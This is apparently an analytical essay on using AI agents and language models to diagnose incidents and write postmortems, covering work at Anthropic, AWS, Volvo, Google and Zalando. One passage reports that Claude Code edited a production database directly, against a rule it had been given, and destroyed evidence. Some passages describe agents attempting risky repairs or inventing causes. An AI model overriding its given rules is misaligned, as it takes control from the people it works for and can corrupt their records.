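Anthropic's published reports can give more than one cause for a failure. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) relays the company's explanation for two months of complaints that Claude Code had become worse. Engineers traced the complaints to three separate problems in the software around the model. In one, a change meant to clear old reasoning from an idle session once kept clearing it every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.

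### Fixation and second opinions

Fixation, or tunnel vision, occurs when a responder keeps pursuing one hypothesis long after it has stopped producing results. Hochstein (2026), in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, argues that a single AI agent will never escape it completely. Coding agents already persist with unproductive approaches until a person redirects them, and very intelligent people also get stuck, so greater intelligence is unlikely to solve the problem completely. Responders still have to recover from every incident, including those in which the agent is stuck. Teams protect themselves by bringing in people who see the system differently, and sometimes one of them only needs to ask how everyone knows that the problem is X and not Y.

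The analogy with people is imperfect, since an engineer can restart an agent with no memory of its failed hypothesis. Anchoring, a closely related failure, also appeared in fewer than a quarter of the Waterloo transcripts under every workflow. But a restart would not have helped with the cache problem, because Claude gave the capacity answer afresh in each outage. The error came from its starting assumption, which ten copies of Claude would probably have shared. Palcuie had different experience and so could correct it.

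Somarouthu's team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the servers behind Kiro, a coding assistant. To add variety, the team puts ambiguous judgments to models from three providers, as Somarouthu describes in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. If the models disagree, the agent gathers more evidence. The agent must also rule out competing hypotheses before it reaches a conclusion.

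That agent rejected a capacity explanation much like Claude's. An alarm suggested that a whole model was short of capacity, but the agent matched every error to its routing record and found that 96.5% came from two of the isolated groups of servers. Those groups had uneven quotas, and the agent's checks also exposed a hidden bug in another service. Somarouthu is describing a product that the team sells, and one success doesn't show how often the agent is wrong. But the case shows that an agent can reject a plausible capacity explanation if it has detailed records and a reason to test alternatives.

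More investigators also need more coordination. Hochstein points out that somebody has to keep track of which hypotheses are open, who is testing them and what has changed. An AI tool can summarise the situation for a newcomer, but the summary soon goes out of date. In February 2026, Hochstein knew of many products that diagnosed incidents but none that managed the response.

### Should agents respond first?

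In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) proposes that agents take every alert and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Companies set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore small problems that later become outages. An agent could check thousands of weak signals, investigate several hypotheses in parallel and hand over its evidence if it got stuck. Tane argues that engineers now release agent-written code so quickly that human investigation limits how fast a company can work. Tane is building a company, polylane, on this idea.

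Anthropic already uses Claude as first responder when the systems that build and test new code fail, according to its article *Claude on call*. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. When an engineer reported one evening that about 44 tests were not running, Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a setting that morning. The engineer reversed the change, and Claude confirmed that the error rate had returned to normal. Before each investigation, Claude reads a log of past incidents and their fixes, which supplies some of the history that Palcuie found missing. Engineers still steer the work and approve code fixes. The article does not report how often Claude's diagnoses are right, and a broken test system is usually less urgent than an outage that customers can see.

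Such a log can also preserve mistakes. Somarouthu reports that the Kiro agent's memory once stored raw ticket comments as if they were corrections, and the agent treated them as operational wisdom in later sessions. If somebody recorded a lost cache as a capacity shortage, the next investigation would start from the wrong cause.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a tool that gives the on-call engineer "a single, credible lead" and suggests how to verify it. In Google's controlled comparisons, the tool cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. It offers one cause by design, which is sensible if the engineer does verify it. The 10% figure doesn't show whether people later learned the other causes.

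Tane proposes that doubters run their own trial. For two weeks, an agent posts its assessment of the team's noisiest alert before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often people reached a conclusion that the agent had not. The trial favours the agent because an alert that everyone ignores is probably an easy case, two weeks may not include a serious outage, and engineers who read the agent's answer first may adopt it, as Palcuie feared new colleagues would. Having an engineer write down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's would remove that last problem.

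In a direct reply, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about complex ones in which they don't recognise their limits, attempt repairs and make matters worse before a person joins. The responders would then have to understand both the original failure and everything the agents had done. Google has prepared for some of what Hochstein predicts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe an emergency control that pauses all agents' actions and a gateway that sends risky repairs to a human for approval.

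Engineers may also be out of practice by then. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that average repair times will fall but complex incidents will take much longer, because responders learn how a system behaves from routine failures. The article recommends outage simulations as a remedy. Kalache works for Rootly, which sells incident tools and has helped to build such simulations. Palcuie shares the worry and has no settled answer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think preserving manual skills artificially is counterproductive and want engineers to design the agents' safety limits instead.

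### When the repair works

A diagnosis made during an incident can be tested quickly, unlike a written report. Hochstein writes in *Synthesis is harder than analysis* that the AI's output either helps to resolve the incident or doesn't. Google's AI Operator, an agent designed as a first responder, applies this test automatically. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that it waits after a repair, then stops if the alert clears and investigates again if it does not. Palcuie likewise recommends rolling back a suspect release, if that is easy, and watching the errors.

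A repair can also work when the diagnosis is wrong. In the cache outage, the strength of the evidence from adding servers depends on this ratio:

P(errors stop | surge in demand) / P(errors stop | lost cache)

Suppose that adding servers would stop the errors 90% of the time after a real surge and 60% of the time after a cache loss (these figures are invented). The ratio is 1.5, so if adding servers works, the odds of a surge rather than a cache loss should rise by only half. An engineer who had thought a cache loss three times as likely as a surge should still think it twice as likely.

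Repairs can also destroy evidence. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a small concert app that should mark each show as live when it starts. On 2 April the feature failed. When Claude Code was told that the show had already started, it changed the show's status directly in the database, against a rule it had been given. This corrected the page but removed the only chance to check whether the repaired code worked.

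The feature failed again the next evening, for the seventh time in 13 days, because the database held two entries for the same concert. Earlier failures had come from missing time-zone files and mismatched data types. Each fault was real and had its own fix, but the feature had launched without monitoring or alerts, and in March it had been down for two days before anyone noticed.

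## AI analysts made to compare several explanations: vehicle software and AWS

Claude kept giving Palcuie the same explanation for the cache outages. Other engineers have built systems that must produce several explanations and compare them. Slack, the workplace messaging company, had a problem similar to Palcuie's with a prototype that investigated security alerts from a single prompt. Slack's *Streamlining security investigations with agents* reports that the results were sometimes excellent, but that the prototype sometimes jumped to "a convenient or spurious conclusion".

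An investigator may compare explanations to choose the right cause from several candidates, such as whether a surge in demand or a lost cache overloaded the servers. The investigator may also want to describe several causes that acted together, as when the servers lost their cache and Anthropic had too little spare capacity to absorb the extra work. A system built to choose one cause can correctly pick the lost cache and still omit the capacity shortage.

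### Five analysts for a driverless truck

Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs driverless trucks in mines. No one is on board to notice abnormal behaviour, so engineers have to trace every failure to its cause. They often start with a recording of several gigabytes and a brief ticket, which may give a time several minutes after the failure and include the writer's theory about the cause.

In early experiments, a single AI agent accepted the theory in the ticket or settled on the first plausible explanation. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this, partly in response to the Waterloo findings on anchoring. The system first rewrites the ticket as a neutral list of symptoms and stores the theory separately. Conventional programs then find the last normal moment and the first error in the recording and pick out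 unusual signals. A language model condenses these into a timeline and a snapshot of the truck's state.

Up to five AI analysts receive this evidence and work in separate sessions:

| Analyst | Method |
|---|---|
| Structured | Builds a timeline, a causal graph and a fault tree |
| Creative | Applies 5 Whys, Kepner-Tregoe analysis and an Ishikawa diagram |
| Code | Follows messages and function calls through the software |
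| Regression | Looks for a recent code change that introduced the fault |
| Seed evaluator | Looks for evidence for and against the reporter's theory, if there is one |

The creative analyst's three methods search for causes differently. 5 Whys repeatedly asks why an effect occurred, so on its own it tends to produce a single chain of causes. Kepner-Tregoe analysis compares where and when a problem occurred with where and when it could have occurred but did not. For instance, if trucks stall at one loading point and never at a similar one nearby, the cause has to explain the difference. An Ishikawa diagram sorts possible causes into categories so that the analyst does not overlook one.

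All the analysts submit hypotheses on the same form. Each hypothesis is a single causal statement that evidence could refute, labeled with a category of mechanism. The analyst adds supporting evidence and counterevidence with their sources, predictions, causal links between events in the timeline, suspect code and open questions. In the counterevidence field, it must either enter something that weakens its explanation or state that it found nothing.

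A program compares the wording of the hypotheses and suggests which ones to merge. The main agent merges only those that describe the same mechanism. Another language model then rates each hypothesis on how much it explains, the balance of evidence for and against it, how specific its mechanism is, how well it rules out alternatives, and whether it fits the recorded positions and times. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the number of analysts who reached the hypothesis.

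The system's main aim is to choose. Engineers receive a ranked list and check it from the top until they find the defect. A fault tree could express causes that act together, because an AND gate means that every condition beneath it is necessary, while under an OR gate any one of them is enough. But the structured analyst turns each path down the tree into a separate candidate. Take the invented shop whose cart service failed because of a memory leak and a backup job:

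checkout fails = memory leak AND backup job

The tree has two paths, so it produces two hypotheses, the leak and the backup job. An OR gate would produce the same two, so an engineer could not tell from the list alone that the failure needed both.

The form does allow one statement to describe an interaction, as happened in one incident. During a rollover test, engineers tilted a trailer on a ramp with its dump body raised, and a safety check stopped the mission. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping with the trailer still tilted. The restart had created a new check that reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished before then. The reporter had blamed the unloading spot, but four analysts found the real mechanism. One of them, the seed evaluator, came across it while refuting the reporter's theory.

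### Twelve incidents with known fixes

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents, restoring the code each time to its state just before engineers fixed it. They compared it with a single agent that had the same model (Claude Sonnet 5), tools and code. The table gives the number of incidents in which each one pointed to a location that the real fix had changed:

| Location | Several analysts, first hypothesis | Single agent, first hypothesis | Several analysts, top three | Single agent, top three |
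|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 9 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| File | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Function | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The single agent did better in two incidents, and the researchers acknowledge that a difference of two cases in 12 could come from chance variation between runs. Their system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, against $0.94 for the single agent. For the same money, a team could run the single agent nine times and pool its answers. Comparing those pooled answers with the system's would help show whether the gain came from the different methods or from more attempts.

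Two engineers from the driving-software team also rated the top three hypotheses against the known fix. One accepted at least one hypothesis in nine incidents, and the other did so in only four. In three incidents, the system pointed to code that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation.

The rating scale also favoured choosing a single cause. A hypothesis that named "a real contributing factor" but not the defect scored 3 out of 5, and the researchers counted only scores of 4 and 5 as correct. If an analyst had identified a disabled alarm that let a fault go unnoticed, its answer could have been true and useful but still counted as wrong. The strict threshold makes sense for writing a fix, but it is a poor measure of how well the system describes joint causes.

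The timelines may be better suited to that purpose, because a timeline can include several conditions without treating them as rival explanations. Neither engineer judged any timeline misleading. Both said the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight incidents, including two in which they rejected every hypothesis.

### How much agreement is worth

The ranking formula treats agreement between analysts as corroboration. This helped put the right explanation first in the rollover incident, but worked against the right explanation in another. A truck under a reduced speed limit had stopped at a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded the limit and blamed the speed control. In fact, the truck searched for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed, so briefly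 exceeding the limit switched off the search and kept the truck from detecting the edge.

All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory. Only the structured analyst, which had never seen that theory, found the real mechanism, though its hypothesis ranked third. Hiding the theory from that analyst helped here. But discarding reporters' theories altogether would have been a mistake, because in a different incident only the seed evaluator produced the hypothesis that both engineers gave full marks.

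In nine incidents, at least one engineer accepted a hypothesis, and in eight of those the highest-ranked accepted hypothesis had come from several analysts. This is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because the formula makes shared hypotheses more likely to reach the top three, and the engineers rated only those. Agreement among analysts is informative only if they agree less often on wrong explanations, so how often the rejected hypotheses were shared matters as much as how often the accepted ones were.

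Wrong explanations could easily attract agreement, since all the analysts run on the same model and start from the same timeline. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that each analyst names the right cause 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four wrong causes at random. If two analysts err independently:

- both name the right cause: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- both name the same wrong cause: 0.4 × 0.4 × ¼ = 0.04
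- chance that they are right, given that they agree: 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 90%

Now suppose that the shared model makes them behave like a single analyst in half of all incidents, while they stay independent in the other half:

- both name the right cause: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.48
- both name the same wrong cause: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.22
- chance that they are right, given that they agree: 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.22) ≈ 69%

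The same calculation for three analysts gives a stranger result:

| | Independent errors | Errors shared in half of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 60% | 60% |
| Two who agree | 90% | 69% |
| Three who agree | 98% | 67% |

If the analysts can share errors, the third analyst's agreement slightly lowers the chance that the answer is right. Independent analysts seldom all agree, so when all three give the same answer, it is probably no more reliable than one analyst's answer, which is right only 60% of the time.

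*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on HELM, a collection of standard tests. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and slightly more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so agreement between better models is not necessarily more informative.

Shared errors can also make voting counterproductive. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but on some of them, as with the ramp edge, too few others agreed.

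*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) warns that agreement between models from different companies is not in itself evidence that they are right. I think that goes too far. One of its comparisons rested on only 12 questions that both models got wrong. In the example above, agreement still raised the chance of being right from 60% to 69%, even though the models shared many of their errors.

In these studies, different models answered test questions. The truck analysts share one model, which should make their errors more alike, but their different methods may reduce that similarity. Running several copies of one analyst would help separate the two effects. If the copies shared wrong hypotheses no more often than the different analysts did, the different methods would be adding little independence.

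Agreement is also hard to recognise in free text. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, found that their first method for comparing safety analyses reported total disagreement when two models had only used different names for the same things. Matching by shared words worked better, but its match rates were still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than those from matching by meaning. The truck system also starts by comparing wording, although an agent makes the final decision to merge.

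### From alarm to diagnosis at AWS

The agent that triages alarms for Kiro relies more on elimination than on votes. Triage means finding out whether an alarm is real, what broke and who is affected. In the team's own account of its product, Somarouthu describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from one model were stalling partway through.

Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent to investigate it. The agent worked through five stages: orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it had posted its diagnosis to the ticket, which was that responses were stalling silently, customers were affected, and the cause was either a bug in production or capacity scaling. The agent reported that it had ruled out every other hypothesis, linked each claim to the query behind it, and recommended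 a next step. The on-call engineer read the brief, weighed the choice it left open and replied in one sentence.

A drop in availability can come from a capacity shortage, fraud, a bad release or a badly set alarm, and each should leave different traces. The agent can therefore reject a possible cause when the records don't match the traces it should leave. In the earlier case of the uneven quotas, the agent rejected a shortage affecting the whole model because the errors were not spread across every group of servers, as such a shortage should have caused.

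This system also chooses among explanations. An engineer at 2:46 in the morning probably needs that, because a bug and a capacity problem may call for different repairs. But the last two candidates in the Sunday incident could both be causes. A bug might stall responses only while the service is adding servers, and an engineer who picked one cause would miss the interaction. A factor rejected as the main explanation could still have contributed.

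The Kiro team's panel of models from three providers is safer than a vote because the agent acts on disagreements between the models. If two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, even if they often make the same errors.

The team still gives the agent little power to act. It has read-only access to AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. Engineers can require approval for the rest. They also steer the investigation and decide what to do about the diagnosis. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent may draft a new playbook (a set of instructions for handling one kind of alarm), which people review.

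### Language models applying systems methods

Methods based on Leveson's STAMP model help analysts describe causes that acted together. Analysts use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before an accident, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) after one to ask why the controls at each level of an organisation failed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes CAST for serious incidents involving the most advanced AI. Both methods use the same map of who controls what, so a developer that had already done an STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly.

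In *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) guided ChatGPT 3.5 through a CAST analysis of British Airways flight 5390, whose windscreen blew out in 1990 after maintenance staff fitted it with the wrong bolts. ChatGPT's first answer covered only the technicians and their procedures. When the researchers widened the question to include the airline's quality control and the aviation authority, it produced a structure closer to their own but still left out air traffic control. In a third attempt, it placed the controllers under the flight crew's authority.

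ChatGPT 3.5 is very old by current standards, and the official report had already settled the causes, so the model was not investigating an unsolved accident. But its first answer stopped at the technicians, much as the Bhopal investigator stops at the missing slip blind. The answer improved after a broader question, which suggests that the model could describe more of the system than its first answer included.

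Fowler and colleagues then asked for an AcciMap, a diagram that links events to actors from the workplace up to the government. The accompanying text attributed the accident to economic policies, weak regulations and organisational decisions that had created "an environment tolerating or neglecting inadequate maintenance practices". This text names several causes, but one could write much the same about many maintenance accidents. An account of several causes has to explain how they combined in the particular accident.

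In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to apply two systems methods, including STPA, without help. They concluded that both models "failed to use systems thinking" and did not follow up on their earlier answers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports a better result for a narrower task. Language models worked effectively through STPA's checklist for each control action, which asks what would happen if the action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short. Both results can hold, since a model may be able to answer each question on a list without relating the answers to one another.

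Tetteh and colleagues therefore use ordinary code to enforce completeness. For every control action, their program creates a slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe action in STPA, and the model must fill each slot or explain why that kind does not apply. The quality of the analysis still depends on the model. When the tool analysed its own design, a stronger pair of models recovered 26 of its 29 safety principles and a weaker pair recovered 15.

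That tool looks for hazards in advance, but the same approach could work for CAST. A program could create slots for the operator, the supervisor, the company and the regulator, and require the model to explain each one's part, or give a reason to leave it out, before finishing. ChatGPT's first answer about flight 5390 would then have been visibly incomplete. The slots would not guarantee true answers, and a model might fill some with general criticism like that in the AcciMap. They also would not help with an actor nobody had included. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cautions that a STAMP analysis is valid only within the frame it draws, and that a more detailed frame makes it easier to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

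## AI-written incident summaries at Google and Zalando

Most people who hear about an incident never see the logs or the rival hypotheses, only a short account that may have been condensed from a longer one. Google and the online fashion retailer Zalando have published results from using language models to do this condensing. Google's model condensed one investigation at a time, while Zalando's condensed thousands of finished incident reports into a single page.

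### Fifty security incidents in a few sentences

When Google's security team closes an investigation, an analyst writes a summary for affected colleagues, auditors and lawyers. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could write it. They chose 50 incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five categories: cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining on company machines, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the record of each investigation without the final summary. Eighteen of Google's security analysts took part in at least one stage of the study.

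In the first stage, 15 analysts read the records and compared the model's summaries with those colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They found critical details missing from the model's summary in 35% of comparisons and inaccuracies in 42%. The model did worst on malware incidents, where analysts called its summary incomplete in 62% of comparisons.

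The human summaries had gaps too. In 41% of comparisons, analysts praised the model's summary for relevant details, many of which were missing from the human one. They found factual errors in the human summary only 4% of the time.

Kramer and colleagues did not count how many of the missing details were causes. Most of the omissions they quote concern severity, outcomes or repairs. One summary left out that nobody had found evidence of misuse of an exposed key. But another draft omitted causes. The model had written that an intruder compromised a cloud project and that the affected machine was shut down and deleted. An analyst added that the machine was running WannaCrypt malware, and that the intruder had most likely got in through a weak password on an administrator account exposed through remote desktop. The weak password and the remote access both seem to pass the counterfactual test,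 because fixing either one would probably have kept the intruder out. Someone who read only the model's draft would not have known to check other machines for either weakness.

In another incident, the human-written summary left out the attacker's route through remote desktop, which the model's summary included. In a third, the model guessed how a key had leaked. An invented cause can do more harm than a missing one, because a reader who notices a gap can ask about it.

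The prompt may partly explain the problem. It called for two or three sentences, without technical words, covering what had happened, what the investigation had found, what people had done about it and the current status. It did not directly call for an explanation of why the incident had been possible, although one of its two sample summaries included the attacker's route. The length limit is a weaker explanation, because the model's drafts in the next stage had a median length of 349 characters, compared with 264 for the original human summaries.

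In that stage, 15 analysts wrote 142 summaries, 75 of them by editing the model's draft and the rest from scratch. They corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts and changed a median of 27% of the text. Editing was easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but that difference could be due to chance.

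Two other analysts then compared the 75 edited summaries with the originals. They preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 comparisons and the original in 11%, and they rated the rest as about equal. This favors joint work, but the comparison was uneven. The people who wrote the originals may have been short of time during real incidents, while the editors were in an experiment. A fairer test would have compared the edited drafts with the summaries that analysts wrote from a blank page in the same experiment. Of the 13 editors who answered a survey, five thought that starting from a draft gave better summaries and five thought the opposite.

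Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models. Missing evidence would hamper a newer model too, as it did when Claude drafted postmortems at Anthropic. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes a tool at the monitoring company Datadog that drafted postmortems from chat messages and incident data. The tool captured events well, but people were better at explaining the technical context and the next steps. The models could not use infrastructure data to work out causes because the team had not given them any.

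The Datadog tool also gave too much weight to outdated messages. It might repeat an early claim that an incident had affected all regions, even though somebody had later narrowed the damage to customers connected to US West. Investigators often write down guesses that they later abandon, so a model summarising their conversation has to work out which statements are still current.

### From thousands of reports to one page

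Zalando's engineers write a postmortem after each incident and had accumulated thousands of them. Kolesnikov (2025), in *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?*, estimates that reading one carefully takes 15 to 20 minutes, so reading them all would take one person months of full-time work. Kolesnikov's colleagues, who look after Zalando's datastores (databases and other storage services), wanted to learn from all the reports at once.

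They began with NotebookLM, a Google tool for summarising documents. It shortened the reading to about five minutes per report, but it also invented facts and lost the context of incidents. They then built a chain of narrower steps:

| Stage | Output | What it can discard |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | A summary under five headings: issue, root causes, impact, resolution and preventive actions | Causes that the report only hints at |
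| Classification | The datastores directly connected to the incident, or "None" | Incidents in which the connection was real but unstated |
| Analysis | A digest of three to five sentences on the datastore's part in the incident | Conditions that have little to do with the datastore |
| Patterns | One page of themes from all the digests | Rare causes, and which causes occurred together |
| Opportunity | A proposal for investment | Problems that have no obvious project attached |

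Under the prompts, the model must not guess, and its summary must state when something in the original is unclear or missing. This reduces the risk of invented causes, but it also prevents the summary from recovering a cause the engineers never wrote down. Kolesnikov acknowledges that postmortems reflect their authors' assumptions and often leave out subtle contributing factors.

Two of Zalando's published samples, which appear to describe the same incident, show how a cause can be lost in the process. Engineers had upgraded a software library for Amazon's cloud services. An older module still needed code that the new version had removed, so the company's applications could no longer write to DynamoDB, an Amazon database. The summary lists this mismatch as the primary root cause, along with two secondary causes: integration tests were too weak to catch the problem, and code changes had piled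 up before a full release.

The digest explains the mismatch well and correctly says that DynamoDB itself worked normally, but it does not mention the weak tests or the backlog of unreleased changes. An engineer who read only the digest would fix the library versions, and the next faulty upgrade could pass the same tests.

The prompt focused on the datastore's role, which explains the omission, but it also included a request for contributing factors, so the model could have mentioned the tests. The project's main question was narrow too. For each datastore, the team asked, "Why does the datastore fail repeatedly at scale?" That wording implies that the datastore itself fails, which was untrue in the sample incident.

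Combining many incidents can recover what a single digest loses. Zalando's sample page of DynamoDB patterns lists capacity limits, insufficient testing and scaling, errors in application logic, and gaps in monitoring. But it gives no counts and does not show which causes acted together. Suppose ten incidents each involved both a capacity limit and a missing alarm. The page would look the same if ten incidents had involved only a capacity limit and ten others only a missing alarm. In the first case, fixing either problem might prevent all ten incidents, while in the second, Zalando would have to fix both to prevent all twenty.

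Figures on how often causes occur together would help readers too, as they helped Lombrozo's students. Zalando could get these figures by having the model record every contributing factor in each report, then counting the pairs with ordinary code.

### Databases that the reports only mention

The first versions of the pipeline ran on small models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Kolesnikov reports a hallucination rate (plausible but false text) of up to 40% in the summary and analysis stages. One small model invented a DynamoDB incident because "DynamoDB" appeared in the title of a playbook linked to the postmortem. Stricter prompts and human checks brought the rate below 15%, and hallucinations became negligible when the team moved to a larger model. The version described in September 2025 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

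Zalando uses the term "surface attribution error" for cases where the model blames something for a failure merely because it is prominent in the text. For example, the model might confidently explain how Amazon's storage service S3 contributed to an incident when the report only mentions S3. The team added examples of this mistake to the prompts, but attribution errors of some kind remained with Claude Sonnet 4, at a rate of about 10%. Kolesnikov does not say what the 10% is a percentage of.

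The denominator matters a great deal. In an illustrative archive, 200 reports mention a database, which caused 20 of the incidents. Suppose that the model finds all 20 and wrongly blames the database in 10% of the other 180:

- false attributions: 0.10 × 180 = 18
- all attributions: 20 + 18 = 38
- share that are false: 18/38 ≈ 47%

Nearly half of the incidents blamed on the database would then have had other causes. If the 10% is instead the share of attributions that are wrong, the model would make only about two false attributions alongside the 20 true ones.

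On the first reading, the damage is greatest for technologies that many reports mention but that seldom cause incidents. If the database had caused 100 of the 200 incidents, the model would add 10 false attributions, and only 9% of the total would be false. A second illustrative database shows how this could distort spending:

| | Database A | Database B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that mention it | 200 | 40 |
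| Incidents it caused | 20 | 30 |
| False attributions (10% of the rest) | 18 | 1 |
| Incidents blamed on it | 38 | 31 |

Database B causes more incidents, but A appears to be the greater problem. A company that relied on these totals might spend months replacing A, which would bring its own risks and could prevent at most 20 incidents, while the 30 caused by B would continue. Each digest might look reasonable on its own, so the mistake would be hard to notice.

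Surface attribution error differs from a single-cause narrative, because a model can make this error by wrongly adding a database to a list of genuine causes. Asking the model for more causes could therefore make the error worse.

Zalando's main defence is human checking. While building the pipeline, engineers compared every digest in the output batches with the original postmortem and voted it up or down. They later checked only a random sample of 10% to 20% of the summaries in each batch, and people still edit the final report. In the example of database A, checking 20% of the 38 attributions would find three or four false ones on average, enough to warn the team that the total was badly inflated. But if the team corrected only those it found, about 14 false attributions would remain.

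The company also does not trust the models to extract numbers such as lost sales or repair times. It takes these numbers from a separate incident database when it works out which investments are worthwhile.

The published conclusions do not suggest that surface attribution seriously misled Zalando. The analysis found that flaws in the datastores themselves very rarely caused incidents, whereas the datastores would have looked unreliable if the models had simply attributed incidents to whatever the reports mentioned. For the five years covered, Kolesnikov lists only problems with database drivers and two known bugs in PostgreSQL. Most incidents came from how people had configured, changed or scaled the datastores. The analysis also showed that badly configured connection pools and circuit breakers had led to cascading failures in areas that engineers considered stable.

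Incidents involving S3 repeatedly came from configuration mistakes that stopped applications from reaching their files, so Zalando introduced automatic validation of infrastructure changes. Kolesnikov credits this with preventing 25% of later datastore incidents. For ElastiCache, another Amazon service, the reports linked processor use of 80% to slow responses at peak traffic, and Zalando used this finding in its capacity planning.

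The 25% figure would be a substantial return, but Kolesnikov does not explain the calculation. The validator can count the changes it rejects, but somebody has to estimate how many would have caused an incident. Zalando could have people review a sample to do this. The team might also have discovered the S3 problem without a language model, although probably not as quickly, since the analysis now takes hours instead of days.

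### Hochstein's objection to model-written reports

Zalando's models read reports that engineers had written. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (Surfing Complexity, June 2026), Hochstein worries about what will happen when models write the reports as well. Hochstein does not object to using models to gather the data, but sees a danger in having them write the explanation.

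Hochstein argues that people often think they understand an incident until they try to explain it in their own words and find that the explanation doesn't fit the evidence. If a model writes the report, nobody has to attempt that explanation. The model may invent connections between systems or miss an interaction that mattered, and it won't talk to the people who were there. Readers who don't know the details will find its account plausible, and an engineer who delegated the writing to save effort is unlikely to put that effort into checking it.

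Hochstein considers this more dangerous than using AI to write code or diagnose outages. Code and diagnoses are soon tested in practice, but there is "no obvious test for correctness" for a written report.

One of Google's analysts told Kramer and colleagues that writing a summary forces analysts to take a broader view of the case and helps them confirm that the investigation answered every question and that everything makes sense from end to end. They would lose that opportunity even if a model wrote a perfect summary.

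A reader with the original record can catch many errors, so the claim about tests is too strong. Google's analysts found inaccuracies in 42% of comparisons this way. One noticed that the model had described a project owner as working to improve security, a detail that appeared nowhere in the record. A program could help by requiring a source for each sentence, and Datadog's tool already cites specific chat messages for important claims. But checking a summary against the record cannot reveal a cause that nobody recorded.

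Researchers can also test AI models on incidents whose causes they already know. For *SLS-Bench*, Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) turned 90 real incident reports into synthetic ones, each with a reference summary and an average of 56,000 lines of logs. Models had to describe the system, trace the incident phase by phase and explain the cause. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.73 out of 1. The top models scored close to the maximum for their overall diagnosis, but usually only 0.7 to 0.8 for the timeline and for supporting their claims with evidence.

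GPT-5.4 is no longer among the best models, so current scores are probably higher. The pattern still matters for incident reports, because a report can name the correct root cause and still misdescribe how the failure developed. The test may also make diagnosis too easy, since each synthetic incident has one phase in which a triggering event starts the failure. A high score therefore does not show that a model could explain a failure that grew out of several conditions with no clear trigger.

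A badly designed test can reward the reports that Hochstein fears. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and short summaries of real cloud incidents, with the causes removed, and asked for the root cause of each. The researchers read 375 answers from three models and judged 26.4% of them correct. The low score is unsurprising, because such summaries often contain too little evidence to identify the cause. The models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the answers, which is more worrying.

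In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model incorrectly attributed the problem to a failure in the upload function, probably in "the backend service, API, or database". Its answer still scored well on automatic measures of similarity to the correct answer. Tran and colleagues explain that engineers often describe causes in the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom. A model can copy A from the summary, get B wrong and still match many of the words in the correct answer.

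Another option is to grade reports with a checklist. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a study of mental healthcare, used a validated tool to score investigation reports on eight questions, each worth up to two points. A grader can use such a tool to identify a shallow report, but can't tell from the report alone whether a well-argued explanation is true.

The hardest test of an incident report is whether its recommended repairs prevent similar incidents. Organisations seldom apply this test, even to reports written by people. *Investigating the investigations*, which gathered the views of senior healthcare leaders, quotes one as saying, "No one checks later whether the recommendations actually made a difference." The lack of testing becomes more dangerous with language models because they can produce many more untested reports, and because their polished prose gives readers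 less reason for doubt.

### What people leave out

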